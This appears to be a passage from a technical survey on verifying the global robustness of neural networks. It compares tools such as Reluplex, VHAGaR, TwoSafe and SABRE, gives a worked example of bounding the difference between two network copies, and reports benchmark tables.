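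The starting box also contains numbers with the digits 0 or 2, which do not represent any tape. A continuous function that maps the whole box to valid tapes must send every point to the same tape, so Bournez and colleagues' network instead checks the digits as it reads them. If it finds an invalid digit, the fourth coordinate becomes positive and never returns to 0. This coordinate is 0 throughout the target box, so invalid starting points cannot reach it.

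We run two copies of the network side by side to check whether two nearby starting points can move more than δ apart. The combined network is eight units wide, and the upper bounds do not change. A violation still has a short proof when the step limit is written in unary, and a proof of at most exponential length when the limit is written in binary. Without a limit, a computer can search for a violation one step at a time, but the search never ends if there is none.

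## What verifiers achieve on local and global queries

A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute a property of a network. Existing verifiers can handle much larger networks when checking local robustness than when checking global robustness. According to Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, local tools handle thousands of units, while earlier tools for confidence-threshold robustness handled tens at most. Much of the progress on global queries since 2017 has come from tracking how much each unit's value can differ between the two copies of the network.

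### Early results with Reluplex

In 2017, Katz and colleagues reported that their solver, Reluplex, could verify local robustness for networks with several hundred units but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen. Reluplex first sets aside the on–off rules and solves the linear part of the problem. As it does so, it derives bounds that often show a unit is always on or always off in the region of interest, so it doesn't have to try both states of that unit.

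Katz and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to the larger region, which leaves more units undecided, and partly to the second copy.

They published timings only for local queries, and these vary widely. On one of the collision-avoidance networks with 300 units, they tested five inputs with ε = 0.018 and three output tolerances. Most queries took between 7 and 25 minutes on one machine. For one input, however, Reluplex took 5 seconds to refute a tolerance of 0.01 and more than ten hours to prove a tolerance of 0.03.

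They also hoped to speed up global queries by dividing the domain into parts and giving each part to a different machine. The parts have to overlap by at least ε, because a violation consists of two inputs, which can fall on opposite sides of a cut. For example, if we cut the interval from 0 to 1 at 0.5 with no overlap, no machine checks the pair (0.49, 0.51).

### Why separate bounds fail

Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, give a small example of what goes wrong when a verifier treats the two copies separately. The network has two inputs between −1 and 1 and computes

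h₁ = max(0, x₁ + 0.5x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − 0.5x₁)

f = max(0, h₁ − h₂)

For ε = 0.1, f can change by at most 0.2. For example, moving from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4) raises f from 0.5 to 0.7.

Many verifiers save time by computing a range for each unit from the ranges of the units before it. If we do this for each copy on its own, h₁ and h₂ both range from 0 to 1.5, and so does f. This shows only that the two outputs differ by at most 1.5, which is 7.5 times the true maximum. The calculation doesn't depend on ε, so we would get the same bound for ε = 0.0001.

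Suppose we also compute a range for the difference between the copies at each unit. The weighted sum x₁ + 0.5x₂ changes by at most 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15. Applying max(0, ·) to two numbers never moves them further apart, so h₁ also changes by at most 0.15. The same is true of h₂, so f changes by at most 0.3.

This is still more than 0.2 because the calculation combines the worst cases for h₁ and h₂, which can't occur together. Raising h₁ by 0.15 requires both inputs to go up by 0.1, but lowering h₂ by 0.15 requires x₁ to go up and x₂ to go down.

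The cruder method, which computes ranges unit by unit, is good enough for a local query. Within 0.1 of the input (0, 0), it gives f a range of 0 to 0.15, while the true range is 0 to 0.125. So an approximation that overestimates the range by 20% locally can overestimate it by a factor of 7.5 globally.

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues describe an extreme case in which two copies of their small example network receive the same input, so the true difference between the outputs is 0. Subtracting the approximations of the two outputs gives a range from −1 to 1, which is too wide to prove that the outputs are equal, whereas tracking the difference gives exactly 0.

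Doubling the network is therefore a correct way to pose a global question to an ordinary verifier, but verification is often slow. Boetius and Leue, whose construction produces such networks automatically, say that specialised techniques like that of Wang and colleagues are still needed. They see their construction partly as a way to compare general-purpose verifiers with specialised ones.

### Bounding the change layer by layer

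Wang and colleagues adapted difference tracking to bound output stability. For a given ε, their method computes a δ for which the network is certainly stable, though a smaller δ may also work.

The method goes through the network one layer at a time. For each unit, it solves small optimization problems over the last two or three layers to find the ranges of the unit's value and of the difference between the copies. It replaces most of the on–off rules with linear inequalities and keeps the exact rule only for a limited number of units where the approximation could be worst. The number of problems grows in proportion to the number of units.

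Wang and colleagues compared it with two exact methods, a newer version of Reluplex and a mixed-integer program for the doubled network. They used networks that predict a car's fuel consumption and set ε = 0.001.

| Hidden units | Reluplex | Mixed-integer program | Layer by layer | Exact δ | Certified δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 s | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | 0.0583 | 0.0657 |
| 12 | 130 s | 0.2 s | 0.4 s | 0.0527 | 0.0722 |
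| 16 | 8 h | 0.8 s | 1 s | 0.0496 | 0.0653 |
| 32 | over 24 h | 74 s | 5 s | 0.0481 | 0.0673 |
| 64 | over 24 h | over 24 h | 50 s | unknown | 0.0731 |

Going from 12 to 16 units adds eight on–off choices to the doubled network, which multiplies the number of possible patterns by 256. Reluplex took about 220 times as long, but the mixed-integer program took only four times as long. The growth rate depends on the solver as well as the problem, so Reluplex's slowdown alone does not show that the doubled exponent determines running time in practice.

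Where the exact answer is known, the certified δ is 13% to 40% too high. For larger networks, Wang and colleagues could only compare it with the largest change an attack found, starting from images in the dataset. On a handwritten-digit network with 5,824 hidden units and ε = 2/255, their method took 3.5 hours and certified that one of the outputs changes by at most 1.521. The attack found a change of 0.519, so the true maximum lies between these numbers.

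A loose bound can still be useful. In a simulated driving test, a network estimated from a camera image how far away the car in front was, and a controller used the estimate to keep a safe distance. Wang and colleagues calculated that the system stays safe as long as the estimate is off by at most 0.14. On the dataset, the network's own error was at most 0.073. They certified that changes of up to 2/255 per pixel move the estimate by at most another 0.0568, for a total error of at most 0.1298. In more than 1,000 minutes of simulation under attack, the error never exceeded 0.14. When they allowed changes of 10/255, about 17% of the simulations reached an unsafe state.

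### Bounding κ* within three hours

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen built a verifier, VHAGaR, to compute the minimal globally robust bound κ*. It gives the dual problem to a mixed-integer solver, which raises a lower bound on κ* and lowers an upper bound until they meet or time runs out. Two additions speed up the computation.

The solver receives the dependencies between the two copies described in the previous section, such as equal states for units that the perturbation cannot affect.

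VHAGaR also runs an attack before the solver starts. The attack takes up to 10,000 inputs with a wide range of confidences and adjusts them all by gradient steps to find vulnerable inputs with higher confidence. Every vulnerable input it finds gives a lower bound on κ*.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested networks with 20 to 2,077 units on three image datasets, with a three-hour limit for each pair of original class and target class. They compared VHAGaR with Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. Marabou checks only one threshold at a time, so they ran it inside a binary search. They express the bounds as percentages of the network's highest confidence in the class on any input. The average gap between the lower and upper bounds was 1.9 percentage points for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou.

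No confidence can exceed 100%, so an upper bound of 181% gives no information, and a method could report a gap of 100 without analyzing the network. These averages cover seven kinds of perturbation, including rotations and blackened patches, while the table below shows only the perturbation in which every pixel can change by up to ε = 0.05.

| Network | Units | VHAGaR | Time | Marabou (3 h) | Highest confidence in the dataset |
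|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 100 | 57–58% | 4 min | 30–157% | 73% |
| Digits, convolutional | 550 | 23–44% | 3 h | 3–181% | 30% |
| Digits, larger convolutional | 2,077 | 25% | 5 min | 0–304% | 42% |
| Clothing, convolutional | 550 | 30–59% | 3 h | 7–224% | 46% |

When the perturbation changes every pixel, VHAGaR's gap is more than 20 points on two of the four networks. This perturbation is probably harder because changing every pixel removes the equalities between the copies. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested their additions on brightness changes, blackened squares, patches and shifts, but not on the every-pixel perturbation. In that test, VHAGaR was 78.6 times as fast as the plain mixed-integer program.

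Network size does not predict difficulty here. The 2,077-unit network took five minutes, while the 550-unit network took the full three hours allowed. The 100-unit network was trained adversarially, on attacked images, and its bounds were nearly exact after four minutes.

The last column shows whether a guarantee covers any realistic images. For the 550-unit digit network, VHAGaR certifies robustness at confidences above 44%, but the most confident image in the dataset reaches only 30% on average over the classes. That guarantee covers no image in the dataset, although the true κ* could be as low as 23%. For the 2,077-unit network, the threshold is 25%, well below the 42% that real images reach.

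Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also tried to estimate κ* with local tests around 70,000 images from the dataset. For the 550-unit digit network, the most confident vulnerable image these tests found was at 12%, while VHAGaR found a vulnerable input at 23%. Averaged over all experiments, VHAGaR's lower bounds were 9.2 times as high. Testing many real images one by one can therefore miss the inputs that determine κ*.

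### Softmax confidence

The 2024 method of Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues also runs on Marabou, but it checks a single threshold and measures confidence with softmax. They tested it on networks with up to 15 ReLU units. The error of their softmax approximation grows with the number of classes. With five classes it can reach 0.40, enough to confuse 90% confidence with 50%.

TwoSafe, a 2026 tool by Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, avoids much of this error by checking a linear condition instead of whether the softmax confidence exceeds 90%. The condition requires the highest score to be more than ln 9 (about 2.2) above every other score. Every output with confidence above 90% meets it. Some outputs with lower confidence do too, so the condition can cause a false alarm but cannot cause a missed violation.

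For the network itself, TwoSafe uses zonotopes, which are sets described by a centre and several noise terms that each range from −1 to 1. For one input coordinate between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, it writes a pair of inputs as

x = 0.5 + 0.45e₀ + 0.05e₁

x′ = 0.5 + 0.45e₀ + 0.05e₂

The shared term e₀ puts both inputs in the same area, and e₁ and e₂ move x and x′ separately by up to 0.05 each. The difference x − x′ is therefore 0.05(e₁ − e₂), which is at most 0.1 in absolute value. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues proved in the proof assistant Isabelle that this encoding covers exactly the allowed pairs.

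Simpler descriptions of the two inputs don't work. With only e₀, the inputs would always be equal, and with two independent terms, they could be as much as 1 apart. Adding a shift to x′ alone would allow it to leave the domain, as in the doubled network without its clamp.

TwoSafe passes three zonotopes through the layers, one for each copy and one for the difference. If the result is inconclusive, it cuts the range of one noise term in half and tries again on each half. Cutting e₀ at 0 gives one part in which the inputs range from 0 to 0.55 and another in which they range from 0.45 to 1. These parts overlap by ε, so every pair of inputs at most ε apart lies within at least one of them.

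Athavale, Teuber and colleagues tested four networks with a limit of two hours per query. The smallest has hidden layers of four and three units and predicts whether law students will pass the bar exam. Both TwoSafe and the 2024 method verified it in about two seconds. The table gives TwoSafe's results for the other three. A time on its own means that TwoSafe proved the network robust.

| Network | ε | Threshold | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
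|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle detection, 2 layers of 40 units | 0.001 | 60%, 70% | timeout | timeout |
| | | 80% | timeout | 58 s |
| | | 90% | 0.7 s | 38 s |
| | | 99% | 2.4 s | 5.4 s |
| Collision avoidance, 6 layers of 50 units | 0.001 | 60% | timeout | 6,914 s |
| | | 70% | 6,742 s | 6,355 s |
| | | 99% | 182 s | 146 s |
| Activity recognition, 500 units | 0.001 | 60% to 99% | 1–2 s | 6–12 s |
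| | 0.01 | 60% | out of memory | counterexample, 11 s |
| | | 70% | out of memory | timeout |
| | | 80% | timeout | timeout |
| | | 90% | timeout | 11 s |
| | | 99% | 2.5 s | 7.2 s |

Across all four networks, including the law-school one, TwoSafe settled 28 of 40 queries, 12 of 20 for the asymmetric condition and 16 of 20 for the symmetric one. The 2024 method settled only the four queries on the law-school network. On the other three networks, it ran out of time or memory on 26 queries and raised false alarms on the remaining ten.

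Higher confidence thresholds are usually quicker to verify, but the guarantee may be empty, since a network that never reaches 99% confidence is trivially robust at a 99% threshold. TwoSafe found inputs that reach the threshold on every network except the collision-avoidance one, so the guarantees for that network may be empty.

The domain for that network also covered only part of the input range. After scaling to the range from −1 to 1, two of its five inputs could vary only over an interval of length 0.05, and a third over one of about 0.08. All 561 inputs of the activity-recognition network could vary over the whole domain, yet it was much easier to verify at ε = 0.001. It was trained with a method that favours small weights, which earlier work had found to help verification.

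### Splitting on differences

Most exact local verifiers use some form of branch and bound. They compute an approximate bound and, if it is inconclusive, split the problem into two smaller ones and repeat the process on each. They usually split on whether a chosen unit is on or off. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (August 2026) introduces SABRE, a tool that instead splits on which of the two copies of the network has the larger weighted sum at a chosen unit.

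In the example of Wang and colleagues, the weighted sums of the two copies of h₁ differ by an amount d between −0.15 and 0.15. Their linear approximation lets the values of h₁ differ by anything from (d − 0.15)/2 to (d + 0.15)/2. When d is 0, the two copies must be equal, but the approximation still allows a difference of 0.075 in either direction. Treating d ≥ 0 and d ≤ 0 as separate cases removes this error. When d ≥ 0, for example, the difference in h₁ is between 0 and d.

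Some uncertainty remains even after SABRE has split on every unit. The difference in h₁ is 0 if the unit is off in both copies and d if it is on in both, and the sign of d does not determine which case holds. SABRE is therefore incomplete, meaning it can fail to settle a query however long it runs.

The experiments cover 817 queries about output stability. SABRE first calls RaVeN, an existing approximate method, and starts splitting only if RaVeN fails. The table also shows how many additional queries the usual on–off splitting could solve after RaVeN, counting the better of two versions on each benchmark.

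| Benchmark | Units | Queries | RaVeN | Added by SABRE | Added by on–off splitting | Share solved by RaVeN and SABRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 | 12 | 47% |
| Digits, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 | 27 | 54% |
| Digits, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 | 8 | 32% |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 31 | 21% |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 | 24 | 36% |

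RaVeN and SABRE together solved 319 queries, or 39%. The time limits were 7 minutes for collision avoidance, 10 minutes for digits, and between 30 minutes and two hours for the other two benchmarks.

SABRE does worse than on–off splitting on the CIFAR-10 network only when ε is small. At ε = 1/256, SABRE added 5 solved queries and on–off splitting added 16, while at ε = 3/256 they added 8 and 4. A small ε keeps the differences between the copies small, so splitting on them gains little. This network also has unusually many undecided units, so each split removes only a small part of the error. A tool could combine both kinds of split, but it would need a rule for choosing between them.

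For the image networks, SABRE's "global" queries cover only a small part of the input space. The domain is a box around one image from the dataset, in which each pixel can vary by between 2/256 and 12/256 in either direction. Both inputs can be anywhere in that box, so these queries still need two copies of the network, but they avoid the large domain that Katz and colleagues considered the main difficulty.

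In one experiment, a larger input domain made queries harder for SABRE to solve. On a sample of 45 queries, SABRE solved 41 when an eighth of the input coordinates could vary, but only 24 when all of them could. The average number of undecided units rose from 17 to 406, out of 2,068 in the two copies of the network together. The second copy cannot explain the change, because both copies were present throughout.

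### Comparing the results

Network size is a poor basis for comparing these tools because they solve different problems. The method of Wang and colleagues always produces some bound on the output change, so the 5,824-unit network counts as a success even though the bound may be nearly three times too high. SABRE has to prove a particular bound, and fails if its approximation is slightly too loose. VHAGaR and TwoSafe deal with changes of class, and they measure confidence differently.

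The tools have also rarely been compared on equal terms. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues point out that global robustness has no standard benchmarks, so they chose networks from earlier papers. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen could not run the method of Wang and colleagues because its code was unavailable, and they had to adapt Marabou to a task it was not designed for.

Running times can also mislead us about which questions are hard. For the particle-detection network at 90%, TwoSafe proved the asymmetric condition in 0.7 seconds. That proof also implies the weaker symmetric condition, which TwoSafe took 38 seconds to prove separately. For the activity-recognition network at 60% and ε = 0.01, the symmetric query produced a counterexample in 11 seconds. The same pair of inputs violates the asymmetric condition, but the asymmetric query ran out of memory without finding it. In both cases, the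 difference came from how TwoSafe searches.

For the same reason, the gap in 2017 between "several hundred units" and "a few dozen" does not measure how much harder global robustness is than local robustness. Global tools can now handle networks at least ten times as large, although the problem has not changed. A fair test would use one verifier on one network and vary the size of the domain and the number of copies separately. SABRE's experiment with the input coordinates varies the domain but always uses two copies.

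Boetius and Leue take the results of Wang and colleagues as evidence that verifying global properties is feasible, despite the worst-case bounds. One possible explanation is that trained networks have far fewer linear regions than the worst case allows. TwoSafe's results are consistent with this. Two copies of the collision-avoidance network have up to 2⁶⁰⁰ pairs of activation patterns, or about 4 · 10¹⁸⁰, but TwoSafe needed only 168,798 splits for the hardest query it resolved for that network. For the activity-recognition network, TwoSafe completed all of its proofs without splitting.

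However, a small number of splits does not imply a small number of regions, because a good approximation can cover a huge number of regions at once. A short proof may only mean that the output stays well within the limit everywhere. These figures also cover only the queries that TwoSafe solved, and the 12 unsolved queries may involve many more regions. Counting the regions directly would resolve this for a given network, but it is practical only when the network has few inputs or very few undecided units.
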